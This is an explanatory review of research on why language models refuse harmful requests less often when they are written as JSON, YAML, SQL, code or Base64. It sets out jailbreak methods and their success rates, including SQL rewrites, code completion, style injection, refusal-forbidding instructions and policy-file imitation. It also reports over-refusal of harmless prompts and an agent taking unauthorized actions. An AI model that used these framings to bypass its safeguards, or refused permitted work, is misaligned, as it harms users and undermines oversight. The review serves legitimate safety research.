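# Structured-format prompts and jailbreaks: how JSON, YAML and code affect the refusals of language models

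## What structured prompts are and how models learn to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Whether a model refuses depends partly on the format of the request. Models that refuse a harmful request in ordinary prose sometimes answer it when it is written as JSON or YAML (notations for storing data), a database query, or unfinished program code.

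Refusal rates can fall sharply when harmful requests are rewritten in a structured format. In *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of October 2024, refused 99.4% of harmful requests in prose but only 7.9% of the prompts that recast them in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. However, rewriting a request as SQL usually changes more than the notation. It may also hide the harmful words or add new instructions about how to answer. An attacker who fails once can also try another version, and *StructTransform* allowed up to ten. A single result like this one therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of these other factors.

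### One request in three forms

A structured format is text that follows a formal syntax, such as JSON, YAML, XML, SQL or program code. A stray comma can stop a program from reading a JSON file. Such text is not suspicious in itself, and models handle a great deal of it. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give their model a list of available tools as tagged text and instruct it to answer in tagged text whenever it uses one.

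Take a request for a bread recipe. In prose it might run:

> Give me a simple recipe for a white loaf, with the ingredients and then the steps in order.

In YAML:

```yaml
recipe:
  bread: white loaf
  level: simple
  ingredients: []
  steps: []
```

And as an unfinished function in the programming language Python:

```python
def bake_white_loaf(level="simple"):
    """Print the ingredients, then the steps in order."""
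    ingredients = [
```

The loaf, the level of difficulty and the two things requested are the same in all three versions, but the grammar differs. In the prose version, the verb comes first and its object follows directly. The YAML version has only labels and no verb, and its two empty fields imply the request. In the Python version, "bake" is part of a function's name, and "Print" begins a note of the kind programmers leave for one another. Yoosuf and colleagues describe the same scattering in JSON, where the subject, verb and object of a sentence end up in separate nested parts with other text between them.

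The format also changes the implied task. The prose reads as a request for an answer, the YAML as a form to fill in, and the Python as code to finish. The Python ends with an open bracket, so the most natural continuation is the name of an ingredient in quotation marks. A refusal would be unusual there, though a model can still write one.

Here the input and output formats changed together, but they can also change separately. Someone could write the request in YAML and ask for an ordinary paragraph, or ask in prose for a recipe in JSON. An experiment that changes both formats at once doesn't show which one mattered. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which turns harmful requests into code-completion tasks, treats the encoding of the request and the specification of the output as separate parts of its prompts. The dataset behind *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024)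 puts 300 harmful requests into 35 styles, one of which sets the output format by demanding an answer only in JSON.

### How refusal gets into a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most developers publish little about that text, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining total of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages and 6.89%, or 409 billion tokens, came from code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Code made up about a fifth of midtraining, a shorter second stage of 100 billion tokens. Half of that code was in fill-in-the-middle form, which trains a model to fill a gap inside a program.

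Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. To make it answer questions, developers use instruction tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model so that each token of the good answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the answer so far. Much safety training works the same way, but pairs harmful prompts with refusals. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA varied the refusals by type of prompt, so that prompts about self-harm led to answers pointing to a helpline, and filtered the results with a classifier. Developers may then train the model further on pairs of better and worse answers, or with rewards.

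Safety examples are few compared with the other training examples. The counts below are from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the largest model in the family, and cover supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage just described.

| Source and model | Safety examples | Coding examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think 32B | 86,224 | 669,352 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | about 135,000 | about 3.5 million (competition problems only) |
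| Yang and colleagues, Nemotron-Cascade 2 | about 4,000 | about 4.2 million (competition problems only) |

About 4% of Olmo 3's training data is for safety and about 30% is for coding. Nemotron-Cascade 2's listed datasets contain more than 26 million examples in total, and roughly one in 6,500 is a safety example.

One reason for such small numbers is that a little safety data is often enough for ordinary prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Another reason is that a model trained on too many refusals starts to refuse harmless requests too, a fault known as over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful prompts alone. The larger one then refused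 74–84% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and the smaller one 90–94%. Mixing in an equal number of harmless look-alikes lowered those figures to 30–51% and 52–72%, but a few more attacks succeeded.

The balance is delicate in other experiments too. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the developers of a small Portuguese-language model raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. Over-refusal nearly doubled, though they measured it at that point on only 34 prompts. In *DataRx* (2026), better safety generally came with more over-refusal, and on one noisy dataset a larger share of safety examples made safety worse. Developers therefore have reason to keep the safety portion small, and some are now trying to add safety data at a different stage of training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves it to the stage before instruction tuning.

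The examples are also narrower than the rest of the training data. Many are based on public collections of harmful requests, which are mostly short, direct questions and commands. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gathered 69,454 such requests from a dozen collections, and 70% came from one, WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, found that prompts real users had written to get around a chatbot's refusals combined about six tricks each, compared with about two in older public safety data.

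Ren and colleagues argue that safety training mainly pairs natural-language prompts with natural-language answers, whereas pretraining includes plenty of code. A model may therefore be competent in a structured format where its tendency to refuse is weak. This is called mismatched generalization. The explanation is plausible, but they don't support it with a count of the training data.

Developers publish how much structured text they use to teach *skills*, but figures for how much they use to teach refusal are hard to find. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that structured output makes up 4.0% of tokens in the instruction data of another Portuguese model, function calling 2.0% and coding 0.3%. Yang and colleagues devote 15% of one reinforcement-learning stage to structured output. Developers categorize safety data in other ways. The Olmo 3 team lists them by source dataset, NVIDIA's account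 of Nemotron 3 Ultra divides them by language (English plus translations into six others), and the Tucano 2 team sorts its preference pairs into harmful and harmless. None of these breakdowns gives the share of harmful requests written as JSON, SQL or code.

That share is probably not zero. Yoosuf and colleagues note that the WildTeaming researchers had already identified JSON and CSV, a plain format for tables, as vehicles for jailbreaks. They suspect that stronger models resist JSON better than SQL because JSON appears in such datasets. The Olmo 3 mix includes about 40,000 WildJailbreak prompts, and the data are public, so anyone could count the formats. A safety mix that contains code may still not contain harmful requests written as code. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a coding model whose safety mix includes examples of code security, but these teach the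 model to write secure code.

Much less has been published about the safety training of the best-known commercial models. *WildTeaming at Scale* described the safety training data of all frontier models in 2024 as closed, even when the models were free to download. Researchers who attribute the behaviour of a GPT or Claude model of that period to gaps in its safety training are therefore inferring those gaps from the behaviour.

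### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A guardrail is any safeguard against harmful output. One kind is trained refusal, where the model itself has learned to refuse instead of answering. Another is an external filter, which is separate software that checks the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. *WildGuard* (2024) describes one such filter, a smaller language model trained on 86,759 items to label harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

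A model's refusal can be difficult to distinguish from a filter's block from the outside. Yoosuf and colleagues reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the model's host. OpenRouter, the host and the developer may each apply filters, and OpenRouter does not disclose which are active. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore reflect the model together with any filters applied to it.

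A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training was meant to withhold. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses a narrower definition, in which a jailbreak adds text around the request but leaves the request itself unchanged. This would exclude most SQL rewritings, because they change the form of the request.

Prompt injection is a different problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a bread recipe, and the page contains a hidden line telling the model to recommend one brand of flour. If the model obeys, the injection has succeeded, even though nobody asked for anything a model would normally refuse. The person typing is often the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak that person is usually the one who wants the forbidden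 answer.

The literature does not always clearly distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another filter model, describes a dataset from a game in which players tried to "jailbreak" a model and calls the winning entries prompt injections. Structured formats appear in both kinds of attack, because tools often return results to a model as JSON. A finding about one kind does not necessarily apply to the other.

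### Counting refusals and successes

This research repeatedly uses two measures. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one allowed attempt yields a response judged harmful. The two rates need not add up to 100%. Suppose a researcher rewrites four harmful requests as database queries and sends two versions of each.

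| Request | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | Harmful answer |
| B | Empty table | Harmless answer on another subject |
| C | Explanation of the query's syntax | Refusal |
| D | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |

The model refused two of eight prompts, so the refusal rate is 25%. Two of four requests, A and D, produced a harmful answer at least once, so the attack success rate is 50%. Three responses were neither refusals nor harmful, because the model misread the prompt or dealt with the syntax and ignored the request. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would therefore overstate how many prompts worked, giving 75% when only three of the eight did.

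When Yoosuf and colleagues sent encoded text to a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, it refused just 8.6% of the prompts, but the attack success rate was only 5.4%. The model tended to stop at the decoding step without answering. A drop in refusals may therefore mean either that a guardrail failed or that the model did not follow the prompt.

The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In the invented example, it is 25% after the first round and 50% after the second, and further rounds could only raise it or leave it unchanged. Ren and colleagues gave their attack one try per request, while Yoosuf and colleagues allowed up to ten, so their success rates are not directly comparable. The refusal figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also count different numbers of attempts. Each of the 159 requests was sent once in prose, but the 7.9% is a share of all the SQL prompts, including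 several for any request that needed several attempts.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" is easy, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that it misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and that the number missed varies with each model's style. The paper instead used a second language model to judge the responses, and tested 350 harmless prompts alongside 420 harmful ones. Tests of structured formats also need harmless prompts, because a model that refused the YAML bread recipe along with every harmful YAML prompt would have a perfect refusal rate on the harmful set without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

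## Five explanations for weaker refusal in structured formats

Researchers have offered several reasons why a model might refuse a request in prose and answer the same request in YAML. This section describes five, each with a prediction that an experiment could contradict. To compare them, suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every request for a bread recipe, using only prompts written in ordinary prose. The model then refuses a prose request for a white loaf recipe but fills in a YAML version of the same request.

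### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first is mismatched generalization, which occurs when pretraining covers kinds of input that safety training doesn't. The bread model learned to read YAML in pretraining, but all the refusals in its safety training were responses to English sentences. The second is competing objectives, the basis of the output-demand explanation below. Developers also train models to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, and a prompt can make those objectives conflict with refusing.

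The clearest example in *Jailbroken* used Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. *Jailbroken* tested 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when they were written in plain English, but 34% when both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 3% of the Base64 versions. Another 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not reliably read the code. The weakness therefore appeared only in the model that could reliably read Base64, as mismatched generalization requires.

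Base64 is an encoding rather than a structured format, but Wei and colleagues also name JSON as an unusual output format that safety training may have missed. They had no access to the companies' training data, so they could offer only "indirect confirmation".

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by training a small model on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with material to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input counted as harmful, much as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. The model learned to answer harmful combinations with a single blank token. The researchers left some operations out of this safety training, although each was equivalent to one they had included. Jailbreak inputs that used the omitted operations produced activations (the numbers a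 model computes internally) close to those of safe inputs, so the model processed them as safe. In a toy model, a gap in the safety examples can therefore be enough for a jailbreak to work, even when the meaning is identical.

If mismatched generalization is the explanation, refusals trained in one format should fail to carry over to others. If the bread model refused requests in YAML as reliably as requests in prose, with no YAML refusals in its training, this explanation would be wrong for that model.

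Safety training does sometimes carry over. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training led an agent, a model that acts by using tools, to take fewer profitable but unauthorized actions. The reduction persisted when the researchers changed the documents, the names and the form of the tool commands. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes models trained to reason over written safety rules before answering, and reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measured reasoning skill, not refusals, but found that gains from training on knowledge-heavy prose tasks carried over to maths and code, so code does not in itself prevent transfer from prose. Gains from maths and code did not carry over to those prose tasks.

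Other experiments found that refusal training transferred poorly. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), tuning a model to refuse three kinds of unfinished harmful text made it more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), Wang, Qin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse direct harmful questions. It handled those well but did badly on four less direct kinds of attack, including requests in the past tense. When the researchers drew 128 answers to each prompt and kept the best, attack success fell by an average of 60%. They concluded that the model already had the knowledge to deal with these prompts, but that refusal training had taught it "superficial shortcuts". Keeping the best of 128 answers is a generous test, since a single refusal may be enough to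 pass, but the result still suggests that the model fails partly because it doesn't use what it knows. Training it to reason about each request improved its results on unfamiliar attacks.

Refusals may carry over better to new formats when the safety training was more varied. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for models trained on trick questions. If such training makes a model less sensitive to surface wording, the benefit extends to a new framing when the training questions varied in similar ways. If the new framing has little in common with that variation, there is no guarantee of a benefit. Mismatched generalization is therefore more useful as a claim about degree. Refusals should weaken as a format gets further from the safety examples, but weaken less when those examples are varied.

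### Task cue

Code and configuration files usually appear in harmless work. A model trained on millions of ordinary functions may therefore treat code syntax as the start of a routine job and finish the code. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on code gives models a bias towards completing it, even when that is unsafe. When they put harmless code before a harmful prompt, models became more likely to produce harmful code. Yoosuf and colleagues point out that data formats such as JSON are similarly associated with storing and transferring information. Grammar alone may also act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) cut one model's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5% by adding a sentence pattern from its reasoning exercises, although some patterns from maths problems raised it.

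If this explanation is right, the model has no trouble reading the request, and refusals should fall even when the harmful request is fully legible, for instance as a complete English sentence inside a Python string. Ren and colleagues came close to testing this with an attack that put the whole request in one readable string. It succeeded on 51% of requests on average across eight models, ranging from 12% for one version of GPT-4 to 94% for GPT-3.5. However, the prompts also told the model to extract a task and fill in an output structure, so the string was not the only change.

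*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that syntax alone is enough to weaken refusal. The coding agents it tested mostly kept refusing when the researchers moved a harmful prompt into a CSV file or presented it as a single code edit. If the agents took a file format alone as a sign of low risk, they should have complied more often.

"Code" may also be too broad a category. *Willing but Unable* (2026) asked models to write code with a known security flaw, using identical instructions but different surrounding code. A model with 7 billion parameters refused about 73% of the prompts when the surrounding code was a long web application, and 5% when it was a short snippet. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because the longer programs look more like the harmful examples in safety training. If so, some code makes refusal more likely, and a test that uses one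 kind of program can't show how all code affects refusal.

A model also needs past examples to learn that a syntax usually accompanies harmless work, and a newly invented syntax has none. Yoosuf and colleagues had a language model invent new syntaxes, and attacks using these succeeded on up to 97% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An invented syntax can still resemble code in general, so the task cue may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

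### Concealment

A structured rewrite often makes the purpose of a request harder to recognise. It may rename the important words, scatter them across fields or encode them. The bread model might have refused the verbless YAML version if it had recognised it as a request for bread. Under the concealment explanation, then, the model fails to recognise the request, whereas under the task-cue explanation it recognises the request and the failure comes afterwards.

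A model could also fail to recognize a harmful request because it is handling too many other tasks at once. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) used the prompt to teach models an artificial code to read and write in. The models then had to translate, compose an answer and judge whether the content was safe, all at the same time. When the code was complex enough, they did worse at the other tasks, including judging safety. The paper calls this "computational overload" and presents it as different from mismatched generalization. Adding refusals in unusual formats to the training data would fix a gap in coverage, but it might do little for an overloaded model.

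If concealment explains the weaker refusals, they should disappear when the intent is legible or when the model first restates the text in prose. In an example OpenAI published, its reasoning model o1 received a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, with an instruction not to show the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 rewrote the request in plain English, compared it with OpenAI's policy and refused. OpenAI chose this single example, and o1 consulted the policy as well as decoding the text, so the restatement alone may not explain the refusal.

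If the model starts refusing again after restating the request, that is only weak evidence for concealment. Once the bread model has written "this file asks for a white loaf recipe", the request is legible, but it is also in prose, where the model learned to refuse and where the code syntax no longer sets the task. Mismatched generalization and the task cue would therefore also predict the recovery. A better test is to make the request legible inside the structured format, which removes the disguise but keeps the syntax. Restatement is more informative when the model correctly describes the request and still supplies the recipe, because concealment then cannot be the reason.

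The same difficulty affects one of Ren and colleagues' main findings. Average attack success was 51% when the request was a readable string, 68% when it was split into separate words in order, and 78% when those words were in reverse order. They attribute the rise to growing distance from natural language. But each step also made the request harder to read, so concealment could explain the rise equally well. For one small Llama model, success fell from 88% to 54% at the last step because the model often failed to work out the task.

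### Output demand

A required answer format can leave little room for a refusal. The bread model can reply with an apology when a user asks for a paragraph, but an apology looks out of place when the user asks for a completed list of ingredients.

Competing objectives may explain why structured formats weaken refusal. Wei and colleagues propose that the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about form, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text. When they asked GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, it answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was only "Hello!". Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal produced harmful answers to 25% of the requests, and reversing the rules reduced that to zero.

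Safety training seems to be weakest once a response has begun without a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that standard training mostly affects the first few tokens, where a phrase such as "I'm sorry" would appear. A JSON answer normally starts with a bracket instead. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* describes a related conflict in unfinished text, where refusing abruptly goes against the model's pretraining to keep the text coherent. The model may still carry internal signals of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signals grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, but are clear only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and are much fainter in the answer itself.

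Training can reduce this weakness. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training models in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response. If the demand for structured output is an important cause of weaker refusal, models trained in stages should lose fewer refusals when a prompt requires JSON.

Software can force a model to follow the requested format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which a program masks every token that would violate a grammar or JSON schema (a specification of the fields an answer must contain). The model then cannot begin with an apology, but it could still write "I can't help with this" in a field that accepts free text.

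If this explanation is right, weaker refusal should depend on the form of the required answer rather than the syntax of the input. The bread model should refuse a YAML request that asks for an ordinary paragraph, and answer a prose request that asks for a filled-in form. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) compares thirteen coding models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, but refused matched requests for working code less often, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. Code syntax in the prompt can't explain the difference, because both kinds of request were in ordinary language. However, a program differs from an explanation in more than format, and safety training may contain fewer requests for harmful programs.

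Added instructions can have the same effect as a required format. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *CodeMimicry*, attribute their attack's success to a "safety generalization lag" in code, a form of mismatched generalization. But on GPT-4o the attack succeeded on 90% of requests with its full instructions and 36% with the code alone. Removing just the wording that forbade refusals lowered the success rate to 32%. Most of the success on that model therefore depended on the prompt's instructions about the answer.

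JSON fits both of the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues identified. They list JSON output as an example of mismatched generalization, but they also tested a JSON version of "style injection", which they explain by competing objectives. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in that test and Claude v1.3 answered 9%. The safety data may have lacked JSON, or a JSON answer may have had no natural place for an apology, and the success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

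### Apparent authority

Models give instructions different weight depending on where they come from. Instructions from an application's developer outrank those from its user, and models should not follow instructions in a web page that a tool retrieves. Special markers in the input label each part. If a model inferred the source of a text from its appearance instead, a user could give their text some of the developer's authority by making it look official.

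Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models do rely heavily on the appearance of text. When they labelled real user messages as tool output, measurements inside four models still identified the text as a user's, with average probabilities of 76–88%. In another experiment, they added text imitating a model's private reasoning to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model had rephrased the same argument in a different style. Absurd arguments succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the style mattered far more than the reasons given.

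Developers often write settings and policies in XML, YAML or JSON, so a user's text in one of these formats might pass for an official instruction. The security company HiddenLayer built its 2025 attack, Policy Puppetry, on this idea. Ye and colleagues tested imitations of reasoning and of user messages but not of policy files, so their evidence does not directly cover it.

If apparent authority explains the weaker refusals, policy-like text should lower refusals more than equally structured text without commands. A fair test would compare two YAML files of the same length and layout, one with rules about how the model should behave and one with only data. If both lowered refusals equally, apparent authority would have added nothing. If only the rules lowered refusals, a further test would have to put them in plain prose, because an instruction can influence a model without looking official.

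*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that several small models refused more often when the prompt claimed that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Different wordings had the same effect. For example, a Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer statement and 12 with another. These statements differ from text that imitates a policy file, but the result is evidence against a general rule that official-sounding text lowers refusals.

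### Two senses of familiarity

Mismatched generalization applies to formats that are common in pretraining but rare in safety training. The model knows such a format well enough to follow a request in it, but may not have learned to refuse harmful requests written that way. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that data formats like JSON fit this description. English prose, by contrast, is common in both kinds of training. A format that is rare in both may be harmless because the model can't follow requests in it, as happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo received Base64.

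The task cue and mismatched generalization lead to opposite predictions about what happens as a format becomes more common. Suppose a model reads two formats equally well, but one is much more common in its training data. Under mismatched generalization, the rarer format should be less safe because it is probably further from anything in the safety examples, whereas under the task cue, the common format should be less safe because the model has seen it accompany harmless work more often.

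Comparing programming languages gives a rough test of mismatched generalization against the task cue. Ren and colleagues found that switching from Python to Go, a less common language, raised attack success on Claude-2 from 24% to 74%, which favours mismatched generalization. Liang and colleagues found almost no difference on a Llama model, where their attack succeeded on 98% of requests in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go, but a difference would be hard to see with rates so close to 100%. The number of attempts is slightly more informative. Python needed the fewest, an average of 1.18 compared with 1.44 to 1.58 for the others. This weakly favours the task cue, although the model that wrote the attacks may have been better at Python.

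Adding examples of harmful YAML requests with refusals to the safety data would not show which of these explanations is correct, because it would both fill the gap that mismatched generalization describes and teach the model that YAML is not always harmless.

### How the explanations combine

Several of these explanations can apply to the same prompt. One SQL prompt could be rare in safety training, resemble routine database work, hide the important words and require a table as its answer. Changing one feature at a time helps to distinguish the explanations, but the results of some changes fit more than one. The table assumes that the bread model has answered a YAML request that also contains some rules.

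| Change to the request | Explanations that predict more refusals |
|---|---|
| State the request in a full sentence inside the YAML | Concealment |
| Have the model restate the request in prose first | Concealment, mismatched generalization, task cue |
| Keep the YAML but ask for an ordinary paragraph | Output demand |
| Replace the rules with data of the same length and layout | Apparent authority |

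Even these pairings are approximate. For instance, a full sentence inside YAML is a little closer to the prose of the safety examples, so mismatched generalization might also predict a small recovery in refusals there.

Features can also strengthen one another. In tests on GPT-4 by Wei and colleagues, the most successful combination used six techniques and drew harmful answers to 94% of the requests, compared with 34% for Base64 alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which still uses Wei and colleagues' two categories, proposes that combined techniques take a prompt further outside the range of safety training than any single technique does. Alternatively, each technique may exploit a different weakness.

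When features interact like this, there may be no single figure for how much of the effect comes from the format. Wei and colleagues also tested Base64 requests and Base64 replies separately on GPT-4. Encoding only the request produced harmful answers to 9% of the requests and encoding only the reply produced 6%, compared with 3% for plain text and 34% for both together. Encoding the request therefore added 6 percentage points when the reply was in plain text and 28 when it was in Base64, though these figures are rough because the test used only 32 requests.

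## Experiments that keep the request and change its form

To measure the effect of format alone, researchers have to send a model the same request in two forms and change nothing else. Attack studies rarely do this, because their purpose is to find prompts that work. A smaller group of experiments comes closer, but most vary English wording, grammar or the type of document, so they provide only indirect evidence about JSON and code.

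### What a fair comparison needs

Both versions of a request have to ask for the same thing, and even a small rewrite can change what is asked. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited one feature of a request at a time and sent both versions to eight models. When a request to do something became a question about whether doing it was acceptable, the refusal rate rose from 52% to 88%. The topic stayed the same, but the new version asked for a judgement instead of help. If someone altered the task while converting a prose command to YAML, they could easily mistake the effect of the altered task for an effect of YAML.

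Every model should also receive the same text. If each model has to rewrite the request before answering it, a model that writes poor YAML will look safe even if it would answer a well-formed version.

The plain and reformatted requests also need the same number of attempts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) inserted each harmful request word for word into ten wrappers, or passages of surrounding text, and counted how often at least one of them worked. The paper warns that this count gives the wrapped request ten attempts and the plain request only one. If a model gave a harmful answer to 5% of prompts purely at random, ten identical prompts would produce at least one harmful answer about 40% of the time. Researchers can measure this random variation by sending the plain request repeatedly.

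Researchers also need to check the judge, which is usually another language model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's instructions, without changing their meaning, could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. A judge might also grade a paragraph more accurately than a filled-in form, so the check should cover every format. Finally, the test needs harmless requests in the same formats, to show whether a format specifically weakens refusal or just makes the model less predictable.

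### One request in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, met most of these conditions. They took 370 harmful requests from two public collections and used five versions of each: the original, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Translation software and a rule-based program produced all the rewrites except the indirect questions, so a safety-trained model could not refuse or soften those requests while rewriting them. None of the versions was JSON or code, and the paper's label "code-switch" refers to switching between human languages.

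Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek received the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test, judged the answers. A person labelled 185 of them without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the labels closely matched the verdicts in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two languages.

No rewritten form consistently produced more harmful answers than the original. Six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and all but one of those were reductions. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5%. Twenty-four requests became unsafe in translation and two became safe. The indirect questions lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%, but Claude judged that only 82.4% of them kept the original intent, compared with 92–94% for the other rewrites, so part of that drop came from milder requests.

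These tests could have missed small effects. In a typical comparison, 26 of the 370 requests changed outcome. At that rate, the tests could reliably detect a net change of about 4 percentage points, but not one much smaller. They would easily have detected a change of 30 or 40 points, as in many attack studies.

Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. When the requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its rate of harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%.

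Different requests failed in different forms, and no single form stood out. Zhou and colleagues counted a request as a failure if any of its five versions drew a harmful answer. By this count, failure rates ranged from 12.4% to 27.8%, which was 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points above the rate for each model's worst single form. Testing only one of the five forms would have found about 53% of these failures on average, and testing three would have found about 85%.

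Five versions of a request also give a model five opportunities to fail, so the researchers checked whether chance could explain the extra failures. They sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at the least random setting. DeepSeek-V3 nearly always phrased its answers differently, but neither model moved from a safe answer to a harmful one on any request. The extra failures in those two models therefore came from the wording. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

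Harmless prompts were about as unstable as harmful ones. Between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts went from an answer to a refusal in at least one rewritten form, while 5–13% of harmful requests went from safe to unsafe. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different topics, but it suggests that rewording a request can shift a model's decision either way. If JSON has the same effect, putting requests in that format would remove some refusals and add others, and an attack study that counted only the removed refusals would report a weakness.

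### Grammar as a cue

Larger effects appeared when researchers varied grammar and allowed more attempts. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms, including commands, statements, passive questions and conditionals. Each version was sent ten times to 16 models and counted as a success if any attempt worked. The conditional form succeeded most often on every model, with success rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

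Both forms had ten attempts, so the comparison is even, but repetition enlarged the gap. For one small Gemma model, the largest increase over commands was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with a single answer generated without randomness. An increase of 24 points is still large for a change of grammar. The models also differed from those in the five-wordings test. All were free to download, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

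Klerings and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. In the public datasets behind three model families, 59–87% of the user prompts that ended in a command or a question ended in a command. To test whether this imbalance mattered, they trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: one with no safety examples, one with safety examples written only as commands, and one with safety examples in varied grammar. The table gives the attack success rate within ten attempts for four of the eight forms.

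| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusals learned from commands carried over well to statements, partly to passive questions and hardly at all to conditionals. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern. The researchers controlled the safety examples, so they knew which forms were missing and did not have to guess what a company's data lacked. Varying the grammar of the examples removed most of the difference in refusals between forms, although responses to commands became less safe because fewer examples covered them.

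Missing safety data explains only part of the gap between conditionals and commands. The model with no safety examples already answered far more conditionals than commands, with a gap of 52 points. Training on commands widened the gap to 85 points.

Shaib and colleagues suggest one possible cause, that models learn to associate sentence patterns with topics. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both follow that sequence, and one model answered "France" to both.

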